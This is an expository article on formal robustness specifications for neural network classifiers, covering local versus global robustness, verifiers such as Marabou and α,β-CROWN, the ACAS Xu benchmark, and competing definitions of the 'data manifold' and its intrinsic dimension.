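# Defining the data manifold in neural network robustness specifications: balls around training points and the problem of large datasets

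## What a robustness specification says about a neural network

A robustness specification states precisely what a neural network must do when its input changes slightly, in a form that a program can check. The idea comes from formal verification, in which engineers prove that software or a circuit meets its specification. Neural networks often have no specification to check against, because programmers usually train them on examples when nobody knows how to write down the rule the network should follow. Robustness provides a partial specification. Nobody can define "a picture of a pedestrian" mathematically, but most people would agree that such a picture still shows a pedestrian after every pixel has changed by an amount too small to see.

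A specification must also state which inputs it covers. Ideally, it would cover the inputs the network will receive in use, often called the data manifold, but nobody has an exact description of that set for images or text. Researchers usually use small regions around the training examples instead. These regions may leave out much of the data manifold, and a large training set is too big to copy into a specification.

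### Classifiers and distances

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed number of classes. It is a function f from ℝᵐ to ℝⁿ that takes m numbers and returns n scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. For an image, the m numbers are the pixel values. MNIST, the field's standard small example, is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Each image is therefore a point in ℝ⁷⁸⁴ with coordinates between 0 and 1, and a classifier for MNIST returns ten scores, for the digits 0 to 9. Many classifiers rescale their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as the network's confidence.

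Defining "slightly" requires a distance between images. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel. The two distances can rank changes differently. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 moves the image 2.8 in L2 but only 0.1 in L∞, while turning one pixel from black to white moves it 1 in both.

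The ball of radius ε around an image x̂ is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. Under the L∞ distance, this ball is a box, since each pixel's value may change by at most ε, independently of the others. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, uses this box for an image of a handwritten 7. One practical reason is that some checking programs accept only linear conditions, such as the upper and lower limits on each pixel that define a box.

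### The 2013 finding

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, for every network they studied and every image they tried, a misclassified neighbour that a person could hardly tell from the original. They called these inputs adversarial examples. To find them, they took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r, measured in L2, that would make the network give x + r that label while every pixel stayed in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution by numerical optimisation. Their results contradicted the assumption in earlier image recognition work that a good classifier behaves sensibly very close to its training examples.

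Szegedy and colleagues' figures for MNIST also show why nobody had found the problem by accident. One small network had a test error of 1.64%. Changes chosen to fool it, averaging 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1), reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images. The bad inputs lie close to ordinary ones but take up so little of the surrounding space that random noise almost never produces them. They also found that some of the same altered images fooled networks with a different design or with entirely different training examples.

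Many attacks and defences followed, and researchers still study the weakness, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Verification had lacked a property worth proving about a network whose task nobody could formalise, and the finding supplied one.

### Two definitions of local robustness

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define robustness as a bounded change of output. A network f is robust around x̂ if, for all x,

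‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small constants that the engineer chooses. The other common definition ignores the size of the scores and asks only that the class stay the same: for all x within ε of x̂, the highest-scoring class at x is the highest-scoring class at x̂. Both are local, meaning that they concern the neighbourhood of one given input.

Papers use similar names for different definitions. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call the first definition "standard robustness", while Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, call the second "standard local robustness". The two papers also differ on the second definition. Afzal and colleagues compare the network's answer at x with its own answer at x̂, whereas Casadio and colleagues compare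 it with the correct label from the dataset. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout a ball therefore satisfies Afzal and colleagues' version but not Casadio and colleagues'.

An invented two-pixel example shows that, of bounded change and unchanged class, one can hold when the other fails. An image is a pair (x₁, x₂), and the classes are "left pixel brighter" and "right pixel brighter". The example uses ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, with L∞ distance for both inputs and outputs.

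Network A gives "left" the score 0.5 + (x₁ − x₂) and "right" 1 minus that score. At x̂ = (0.51, 0.50), "left" scores 0.51, so A narrowly classifies the input as "left". In the ball, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.03 and 0.05, so the score stays between 0.47 and 0.55. It never changes by more than 0.04, so A easily satisfies the bounded-change definition. But at the corner (0.49, 0.52) the score is 0.47 and the answer changes to "right", so A fails the unchanged-class definition.

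Network B is steeper, with a score for "left" of 0.5 + 5(x₁ − x₂). That score is 0.75 at x̂ = (0.55, 0.50) and ranges from 0.55 to 0.95 across the ball. B answers "left" everywhere in the ball, so it passes the test on class, but its score can differ from its value at x̂ by 0.20, twice what δ allows.

The right verdict depends on the input. Network A's image really was almost a tie between classes, so it is hardly a fault that a tiny change flips the result. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical, badly written 7. A drop in confidence from 51% to 49% changes the class but does little harm, whereas a jump from 51% to 91% is worrying even though the class stays the same. They conclude that requiring an unchanged class makes sense only where no true boundary between classes runs through the ball. That requirement is easier to understand, however, because it needs no δ.

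Other variants adjust these two definitions. Lipschitz robustness requires the change in output to be at most a constant L times the change in input. This implies bounded change with δ = Lε and is much harder to meet. None of the networks that Casadio and colleagues checked satisfied it around any test image. Afzal and colleagues take the network's confidence into account. In one of their examples, a small perturbation changes the classification of a horse image from "horse" with 86% confidence to "deer" with 24%, and a relaxed definition allows such low-confidence mistakes. In another, the classification remains "ship" while confidence falls from 96% to 22%, and a stricter definition counts that as a failure.

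A requirement that the class stay unchanged around every possible input, rather than around chosen inputs, is almost impossible to satisfy. Any classifier that gives two different answers has a border between them, and points on opposite sides of that border can be arbitrarily close together. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) identifies the only way to avoid this problem, which is a strip of width ε along the border where both classes tie for first place. Ordinary training does not produce such strips.

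### Preconditions, postconditions and verifiers

All these definitions share a form. A specification consists of a precondition P, which is a condition on inputs, and a postcondition Q, which is a condition on outputs, and the claim is:

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

To specify that network B's classification stays the same around its input image, P requires 0.53 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.57 and 0.48 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.52, and Q requires the score for "left" to exceed the score for "right".

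A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a claim. It looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P and whose output violates Q. If it finds one, the claim is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it establishes that none exists, the claim is proved. In the terminology borrowed from logic, "SAT" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, so the property fails, and "UNSAT" means that the property holds.

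A proof can cover infinitely many inputs because it applies to the region as a whole. In network B's ball, x₁ is at least 0.53 and x₂ is at most 0.52, so their difference is at least 0.01 and the score for "left" is at least 0.55 at every point in the ball. Practical verifiers do something similar on a larger scale. α,β-CROWN, which won this year's annual verifier competition, computes bounds on what each layer can output and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose to decide.

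Splitting can produce too many cases to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. All known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. According to the review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), research has therefore concentrated on incomplete methods, which may give up without an answer. Giving no answer is far better than giving a wrong one, and the competition is scored accordingly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

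Testing takes less computation than verification, but it can mislead badly. Casadio and colleagues drew random points from the balls around images and found that bounded change held on 100% of the draws, and a strengthened form of unchanged class on more than 98%. They then ran the verifier Marabou on ordinarily trained networks for pictures of clothing. Unchanged class held throughout the ball for 1.5% of the 200 images they checked, and bounded change for 0.5%. The comparison is a little rough, since the networks for Marabou had a smaller first layer. The percentages also measure different things, because a single bad point makes a whole ball fail verification but hardly changes the share of random draws that pass. Verification is worth the extra computation because it rules out such points. A deliberate attack is a better test than random sampling, but a failed attack doesn't prove that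 the property holds throughout the ball either.

A robustness proof may not hold for the deployed network, because many verifiers analyze networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, but deployed networks use rounded ones. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found counterexamples in the rounded versions of networks whose exact versions had passed verification.

### Aircraft and handwritten digits

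This can work well when P is easy to write, as it is for the oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the limited memory of certified avionics hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network receives five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft, called the intruder, and scores five possible advisories, which are weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right and "clear of conflict". The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

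According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software formulated the properties to check. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing. Katz and colleagues give its precondition as follows:

| Measurement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Angle to the intruder, from straight ahead | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
| Intruder's heading relative to own heading | at least 3.10 radians (almost opposite) |
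| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these left gaps between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues proved Property 3 for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours of computing. For Property 8, they found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour was then judged acceptable and the property wrong. ACAS Xu is still in the competition, and Ladner and colleagues list 186 combinations of network and property, with 116 seconds allowed for each.

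Anyone who knows what the five measurements mean can read that table, argue about whether 1,800 feet is the right limit, and see which encounters it leaves out. For a digit classifier, the precondition would have to express "x is an image of a seven" as intervals on 784 pixel values. If each interval is the range of values that pixel takes across all the sevens in MNIST, the resulting box also contains ones, nines and a vast amount of grey static. This is because people write sevens upright and slanted, with and without a bar, so a pixel near the middle has ink in some and none in others, and its interval covers most of the scale. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raises the same problem of how one could even specify a car's vision module that must tell humans from other objects. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs already have a defined meaning, as Girard-Satabin,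 Chihani and colleagues (2019) observe in *CAMUS*. They write of the grids of pixel values that count as images that "few of them make sense, and one cannot describe which ones".

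## Why a specification has to say which inputs count

An engineer could avoid having to describe images of sevens by leaving the precondition empty and requiring robustness on every grid of pixels, meaningful or not. Cordeiro and colleagues argue against this. Their argument has three premises:

1. The inputs that a network receives in use are usually only a small part of the input space.
2. By definition, the network should never receive any other input during normal operation.
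3. If it does receive one, there is no reason to require any particular behaviour.

They conclude that a specification should cover only inputs on the data manifold. The first premise is easy to confirm for images. The other two are more doubtful, and some researchers have built verifiers that cover all inputs instead.

### How little of the input space a network sees

An MNIST digit sits in the middle of a 28-by-28 pixel grid, surrounded by a black margin. The outermost ring of the grid contains 108 pixels. If a computer sets every pixel to black or white by tossing a coin, the chance that the whole ring is black is 1 in 2¹⁰⁸, or about 3 in 10³³. Even then, the pixels inside the ring would almost certainly be static. A specification that covers all pixel grids therefore applies almost entirely to static.

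The premise is weaker for ACAS Xu, since most combinations of distance, angle and speed describe an encounter that could in principle happen. Meaningless inputs can still appear even when there are few measurements. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no value encoded as 1 or 0. Treating the two cases separately slows verification, so engineers usually let the value range from 0 to 1. The verifier then also checks meaningless values such as 0.97 and may report a counterexample there.

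The case for restricting a specification to part of the input space depends on which inputs the network will actually receive. That part's small size doesn't by itself justify ignoring the rest, because the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found also take up very little space, yet they are the reason researchers verify robustness.

### Inputs outside normal operation

The second premise is true by definition, because "data manifold" means the inputs that the network will receive in use, but it can't be used to determine which pictures a particular camera will produce. Suppose mud covers the lens of a self-driving car. We could say either that the manifold always included muddy pictures or that the car has left normal operation. The premise is true either way, but in the second case the specification no longer applies, even though the car is still moving.

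Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that correct behaviour on typical inputs is not enough, because deployed systems face disturbed sensors, uncertain operating conditions and possibly adversaries. Conditions also change over time, so a set that describes this year's inputs well may not fit next year's.

Attackers are the hardest case because they choose inputs by studying the network. Ordinary scanning would almost never produce the altered digits that Szegedy and colleagues constructed. If the manifold contains only inputs that arise naturally, a specification limited to it would exclude those digits and miss the kind of failure that robustness is meant to prevent. If the manifold includes whatever attackers submit, it depends on the network under attack and changes when the network is retrained. The usual regions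 around training images avoid this problem by including altered images that no scanner would produce, so they already cover more than the argument strictly allows.

### Strange inputs and abstention

The third premise is convincing when "behaviour" means a choice of class. Static has no correct digit, so it hardly matters whether a network classifies it as a 3 or an 8. But a system can also reject any classification with low confidence and pass the input to a person, which Athavale and colleagues call a common way to limit risk. A bank that reads cheques by machine would want a scan of the blank side to go to a clerk, even if such scans are not part of normal operation.

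This is a good objection to the premise, but it doesn't justify requiring robustness everywhere. A specification that requires low confidence on everything except digits must define which grids are not digits, which is as hard as defining which ones are. An engineer can only write down particular cases, such as grids in which every pixel has nearly the same value. These cases also need their own postcondition, because the network should have low confidence on them, and requiring the class to stay the same would not ensure that.

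### Robustness for all inputs

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) distinguishes three assumptions about which inputs count: every point in the input space, only points that satisfy an explicit constraint, or only points that follow some probability distribution. According to the paper, tools built on automated reasoning make the first assumption, whereas machine learning methods usually assume a distribution and infer it from training data.

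Defining the inputs by a probability distribution gives probabilistic guarantees. For example, *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses a program to generate random inputs and estimates the risk of failure around them.

Global robustness takes the first assumption literally. A classifier is globally robust if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

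Local robustness fixes one of the two inputs at a given image, while global robustness lets both vary.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, acknowledge that their version of global robustness also covers inputs that are meaningless noise. They write that in theory it could be limited to meaningful inputs, but this would require a formal description of those inputs, which generally doesn't exist. They therefore use the set of all inputs as a safe overestimate of the meaningful ones. Cordeiro and colleagues also lack such a description and settle for regions around the training data.

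If a global proof succeeds, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen have the stronger argument in this disagreement. A property proved for every pixel grid holds for every digit, including digits that nobody has written yet, whereas robustness around known images implies nothing about unseen ones. If the proof fails, the counterexample may be two grids of static, and the engineer learns little about digits.

As the previous section showed, this requirement is almost impossible to satisfy, because inputs on opposite sides of a border between classes can be arbitrarily close together. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) notes that only a degenerate network that gives every input the same label could satisfy it.

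Restricting the inputs can make the requirement satisfiable. Izza and Marques-Silva train a classifier with a single input on five points, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. Standard software puts the boundary at about 0.695, which classifies all five correctly but leaves 0.7 only about 0.005 away. A boundary at 0.55 would make the classifier robust around all five points for any ε below 0.15. The classifier would still fail global robustness for every ε, because numbers just below and just above 0.55 would get different answers. The restriction helps here because the data have a gap between the classes, and it would help less with handwriting that is halfway between a 1 and a 7.

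### Excusing uncertain answers

Athavale and colleagues proposed another solution in 2024, which excuses inputs near a boundary if the network is unsure about them. In confidence-based global robustness, the requirement becomes: for all x and x′ within ε of each other,

conf(f(x)) > κ implies class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)),

where conf is the network's confidence in its answer and κ is a threshold. The network may change its answer between a 3 and an 8, provided that its confidence has fallen to κ or below by the time an input is within ε of the change.

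The two-pixel networks A and B from the previous section illustrate this, with the higher score as the confidence. When ε = 0.02, the difference x₁ − x₂ can change by at most 0.04. Network A's score therefore changes by at most 0.04, so every input with confidence above 0.54 keeps its class. Network B is five times as steep, so its threshold is 0.70. Both guarantees cover every possible two-pixel image.

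In 2026, Athavale and colleagues judged this condition stricter than some systems need. Suppose a network is 95% sure that an image shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60% sure of a cat. The 2024 definition counts this as a failure for any threshold below 95%. But a system that rejects every answer below 80% confidence would never use the cat answer. Their symmetric version therefore applies only when the network's confidence is above the threshold on both inputs. For networks A and B, this lowers the thresholds to 0.52 and 0.60.

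A network can also have an extra answer, "too close to call", for inputs near a border between two classes. Some of these networks come with a function that checks, as each input arrives, whether a small change could alter the answer. Nobody then has to describe the likely inputs in advance, but the system must do something sensible when the check fails, and the check itself must be correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier implementations could wrongly certify answers in ways an attacker could exploit. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved it correct.

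Confidence-based robustness does not make a network abstain on strange inputs. A network that is 99% sure that all static is an 8 can satisfy it, as long as its confidence drops before its answer changes. An engineer who wants the network to be unsure about static must specify that separately.

### What global verifiers have proved

Global robustness is harder to verify than local robustness because a single run of the network is not enough to reveal a violation, as *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) points out. The verifier has to compare two runs, and both inputs are unknown. A common method joins two copies of the network and treats them as one larger network.

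Athavale and colleagues used this method in 2024 on networks of up to 50 neurons that predicted outcomes such as credit risk and bar exam results. They proved three of the four networks robust at every confidence above 0.5, taking at most 50 seconds per proof. For the credit network, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness at thresholds above 0.75.

Their 2026 tool, TwoSafe, handles larger networks because it tracks the difference between the two runs through each layer, which gives tighter limits than bounding each run separately. They tried five thresholds between 0.6 and 0.99, and the table shows the lowest at which TwoSafe completed a proof within two hours.

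| Network's task | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | 2024 definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 seconds) | 0.8 (58 seconds) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 seconds) | 0.6 (6,914 seconds) |
| Recognising human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 seconds) | 0.6 (11 seconds) |
| Recognising human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 seconds) | 0.9 (11 seconds) |

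The activity network's result is impressive because it covers the entire 561-dimensional input box. But the network was trained with regularisation that makes verification easier, so other networks of that size may take much longer. ACAS Xu has fewer units but more layers, and its proofs took almost two hours even though they covered only part of the input range.

A proof can also be empty if no input reaches the confidence threshold. Athavale and colleagues found inputs that reached it for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may not apply to any input. Local verifiers, which check one ball at a time, can handle much larger networks. Afzal and colleagues, who also excuse low-confidence mistakes, included one with 138 million parameters.

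Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's results show how much including meaningless inputs can weaken a robustness guarantee. Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the lowest confidence above which no input changes class. They measure confidence as the top score's lead over the runner-up, and report it as a percentage of the largest lead the network can produce on any input. In one test, they rotated the inputs to an MNIST network of 550 neurons by 10 degrees. Averaged over pairs of digits, the threshold was about 80%, but the most confident images in the dataset reached only 30%, so on these averages the guarantee covered none of the images in the dataset.

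They also looked for failures among 70,000 images from the dataset, and the network's highest confidence on any image where the rotation fooled it was 11%. The network therefore coped well with rotated digits, and the threshold rose to 80% because of inputs unlike any in the dataset.

Other results were more useful. For an MNIST network of 2,077 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.05, the threshold was 25% and the most confident images reached 42%, so the guarantee covers at least some real digits. VHAGaR took about five minutes on average to find that threshold.

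Bounded change, the other definition of robustness in the previous section, can hold over the whole input space with no exception for boundaries, because a network's scores can change gradually even where its answer switches. Network A, for instance, satisfies it everywhere for δ = 0.1. But *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that the best existing method for certifying global robustness, meaning robustness over the whole input space, could handle at most several thousand neurons.

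In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this property on networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. Their method and the simpler one it builds on together solved 319 of 817 problems, with time limits of seven minutes to two hours. For ACAS Xu, they limited inputs to the system's operating ranges. For images, they required every pixel of both inputs to be within 12/256 of its value in a chosen image. They call the property global, but for images it still depends on which images they chose.

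### Which purposes need the restriction

A claim that a network gives correct answers must be restricted to real inputs, because static has no correct answer. A requirement that the predicted class never change needs the same restriction, unless the specification exempts inputs on which the network is uncertain. Estimating how often a network will fail in use also requires knowing how often each input occurs.

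For a controller, by contrast, an engineer may want small changes in the measurements to cause only small changes in the output, which makes sense for every input within the operating range, common or not. Restricting which inputs count can even do harm when attackers can submit any input, because they will look for ones that the specification leaves out. A global proof is more useful in that case, provided that the system rejects answers below a confidence threshold and that real inputs reach that threshold.

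Global verification is still too slow for image classifiers of practical size, so engineers have to choose which regions to check. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says that designers would ideally like to understand robustness in all "relevant" balls. To decide which balls are relevant, they need to know which inputs the network will receive.

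## What "data manifold" could mean, and why no exact definition exists

Cordeiro and colleagues define the data manifold as a "distribution of inputs", and then describe it as a small subset of the input space. A distribution assigns a probability to each region of the input space, so upright sevens can be a thousand times as likely as sevens lying on their side, whereas a set only includes or excludes each input. A precondition has to describe a set, because it must determine for every input whether the requirement applies. Anyone who starts from a distribution must therefore decide how to turn it into a set, and some accounts of the data manifold don't start from a distribution.

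### Five readings

Taken literally, a manifold is a smooth surface in ℝᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. A set M is a smooth k-dimensional surface if, near each of its points, a smooth change of coordinates can flatten it onto a k-dimensional plane. A circle is one-dimensional because any short arc can be straightened. For MNIST, d is 784, and k would be the number of independent ways in which a digit can gradually change, such as slant and stroke thickness. The number k is called the intrinsic dimension, and d − k is the codimension. A looser definition allows several separate surfaces with different values of k.

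A second reading takes the data manifold to be the support of the distribution, the smallest closed set that contains all the probability. An input is in the support exactly when every ball around it, however small, has probability above zero. This is the most direct way to express "the inputs the network could receive", but it treats a common input and a one-in-a-trillion input alike.

To leave out the rarest inputs, one can keep only those where the density p(x), the probability per unit of volume near x, is at least some threshold t. This definition has three problems. If all the data lay exactly on a surface of dimension k smaller than d, that surface would have no volume in ℝᵈ and the distribution would have no density. The set also depends on how a file encodes brightness, since a nonlinear change of scale stretches some regions more than others. Finally, the density can be highest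 at inputs that resemble no real data. If 784 independent numbers follow the standard normal distribution, the density peaks where all of them are zero, yet nearly every sample lies about 28 units from that point. Any threshold low enough to include the samples also includes the all-zero point.

An engineer can instead define M as the inputs that the system is designed to receive. For ACAS Xu, this gives exact intervals for five measurements. For images, only the file format is easy to formalise. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in the Vehicle language, where a check called "validImage" requires every pixel to lie between 0 and 1. An image of random static passes this check. A requirements document might say "scans of digits handwritten on our form", which a person would understand, but this isn't a condition on pixel values.

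The last reading relies on human judgement. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2020) describes the manifold as the inputs that people can recognise as images rather than noise, and adds that it is "not easily defined". For digits, one could make this precise by letting M contain every pixel grid to which at least 95% of a chosen panel of readers would give the same label. That defines a set, but the only way to check whether a grid belongs to it is to ask the panel, which a verifier can't do for infinitely many grids.

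### Four difficult digits

These definitions agree about a clean, ordinary 7 and mostly agree about static. The table shows how they treat four harder cases.

| Input | Smooth surface | Support | Density above t | Designed inputs | Recognisable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but real digit | In, if the surface covers all handwriting | In | Out, if rare enough | In | In, if legible |
| Digit with faint sensor noise | Out | In, if the sensor adds such noise | Usually in | In | In |
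| Digit blurred until people disagree | Depends on whether blur is one of the k directions | In, if the camera ever blurs this much | Out, if such blur is rare | Depends on the requirements | Out |
| Realistic generated digit that nobody wrote | In, if the generator is accurate | In, if people could write digits arbitrarily close to it | In, if similar digits are common | Out, if only scans count | In |

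Sensor noise causes problems for both of the first two definitions. If the noise changes every pixel independently, a noisy image has zero probability of landing exactly on a surface with k smaller than d. Almost every real scan would then be off the manifold, which is why people usually say that data lie "on or near" it, often without saying how near. If the noise is normally distributed, it is unbounded and gives every region of the input space some probability. The support is then the whole input space, including images of pure static, so restricting a specification to it achieves nothing. If the noise is bounded, the support is a thickened surface whose thickness depends on the sensor.

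The generated digit raises a different problem, because a scanner and a program could produce exactly the same pixels. No condition on pixels can then accept one image and reject the other. If "designed inputs" means images with a certain origin, the term doesn't define a subset of ℝᵈ.

The blurred digit matters most for verification, because a camera may well produce it although it has no agreed label. Cordeiro and colleagues assume that the network never receives inputs off the manifold in normal operation. This is true if M is the support, but M then includes blurred digits with no agreed label. If M contains only recognisable digits, every point in M has a label, but the assumption is false because the network also receives blurred digits. An engineer who wants correct labels and coverage of everything the camera produces needs two sets, with a different requirement for each.

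### Testing the manifold hypothesis

The word "manifold" comes from the first reading, which is also the subject of much of the research on the shape of data. The manifold hypothesis states that data with many coordinates lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension. This combines two separate claims, that the data are low-dimensional and that they form a manifold. As *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) notes, three lines that meet at one point, like a letter Y, are one-dimensional but not a manifold, because no change of coordinates makes the junction look like part of a single line. A sphere with 999,999 dimensions in a space of a million is a manifold but not low-dimensional. The paper accepts that real data tend to be low-dimensional, but argues that most have branches or varying dimension and so are not manifolds. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) also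 warns that machine learning researchers use "manifold" loosely.

The hypothesis also can't be tested unless it restricts which manifolds are allowed. A smooth curve can pass through any finite collection of points, including 70,000 images of random noise, so without restrictions every dataset satisfies the hypothesis with k = 1. Limiting how sharply the curve bends is not enough, because Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, constructed curves with bounded curvature that wind through exponentially many corners of the input cube.

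Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, therefore limit both the volume and the reach of the surface. The reach is the largest number τ such that every point closer to the surface than τ has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. A sharp bend, or two sheets that run close together, makes the reach small. Let G(k, V, τ) be the family of smooth k-dimensional surfaces inside a ball of radius 1 that have volume at most V and reach at least τ. Given these numbers, an error ε and a set of samples, their algorithm reports one of two findings:

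1. Some surface in G(k, CV, τ/C) has a mean squared distance of at most Cε from the data.
2. No surface in G(k, V/C, Cτ) has a mean squared distance of at most ε/C from the data.

The constant C depends only on k, and "data" means both the whole distribution and the samples. At least one of the two findings is always true. Both are true when a surface fits under the looser limits but none fits under the tighter ones, and the algorithm may then report either. Its report is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the user chooses.

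The theorem assumes that the samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the user must choose k, V and τ beforehand. A negative finding therefore rules out only surfaces within those limits. The number of samples required doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but it contains the factor 1/τᵏ. For k = 14 and τ = 0.1, that factor is 10¹⁴, whereas MNIST has 70,000 images. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) says that nobody can run the test in practice, because the theorem's paper doesn't give the values of key constants.

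Even a positive result wouldn't give a specification its precondition. The result concerns the average distance to the surface, so a few inputs could lie far from it, and the algorithm can establish that a suitable surface exists without constructing one. The theorem shows that the hypothesis can be tested in principle, but not whether it holds for digits or photographs.

*Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) describes a more practical test that lacks the same guarantee. The test fits candidate surfaces to part of a dataset and measures how far the remaining points lie from them. The result depends on how the candidates are built and what distance the user accepts.

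There is good evidence that very small images lie near a surface. Fefferman and colleagues cite a study which found that patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which are points in ℝ⁹, lie approximately on a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface with no separate inside and outside. Nobody has produced a comparable description for images of whole digits.

### How many dimensions data have

Estimating k is easier than finding the surface. On a curve, doubling the radius of a small ball roughly doubles the number of data points inside it. On a two-dimensional sheet the number quadruples, and in general it grows by a factor of 2ᵏ. A common estimator applies this idea to the distances T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ from one data point to its m nearest neighbours:

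k ≈ (m − 1) / [ln(Tₘ/T₁) + … + ln(Tₘ/Tₘ₋₁)].

In many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are all at similar distances from it, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Averaging the estimates over the data points gives one figure for the dataset.

Goldt and colleagues report older estimates of about 14 dimensions for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. Later estimates for MNIST are often lower. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites one estimate of 7 to 13, another of 9, and a network that reconstructed the digits accurately from five numbers.

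The choice of estimator can matter more than these differences suggest. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to 6,742 images of the digit 1, whose dimension researchers generally put between 8 and 11. Seven methods gave values from 7.9 to 15.4, and the eighth gave 84.7. The survey also tested the methods on 698 pictures of a sculpted face, which should have dimension 3 because only the lighting and two camera angles vary. All eight estimates were too high, ranging from 3.5 to 25.7, and the highest came from the method that gave 84.7 for the digit.

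Kiani and colleagues also obtained large values with a different method, which makes 84.7 harder to dismiss as one method's error. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Near a given digit, the model's denoising directions point back towards the manifold. The number of independent directions estimates the codimension, and subtracting it from 784 gives the manifold's estimated dimension. This was 66 for the digit 1 and 120 for the digit 2. For one class in a collection of clothing pictures of the same size, it was 596, which is not low compared with 784. These figures describe what the diffusion model learned, which may differ from the data.

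Scale may explain part of the disagreement. Scanned digits contain noise, and *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes that this noise can change the estimated dimension depending on the scale. A noisy dataset can appear to have more dimensions at finer scales, just as a sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from across a room but three-dimensional under a microscope.

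Low estimates are also suspect because the common nearest-neighbour estimators fall further below the true dimension as it rises, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They also point out that estimates typically rise through a network's early layers, even though most layers can't raise the true dimension. Most layers can stretch distances only by a bounded factor, so they can't, for example, spread a curve into a sheet. They conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension in those early layers, even in relative terms.

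Part of the difficulty is that "dimension" has several definitions. *On consistent estimation of dimension values* (Cholaquidis, Cuevas and Pateiro-Lopez, 2024) compares definitions that agree on well-behaved sets but not on all sets. For example, the rational numbers have dimension 0 by one definition and 1 by another. The paper also proves that several estimators converge to the right value, but only as the sample grows without limit and under conditions on the set or distribution.

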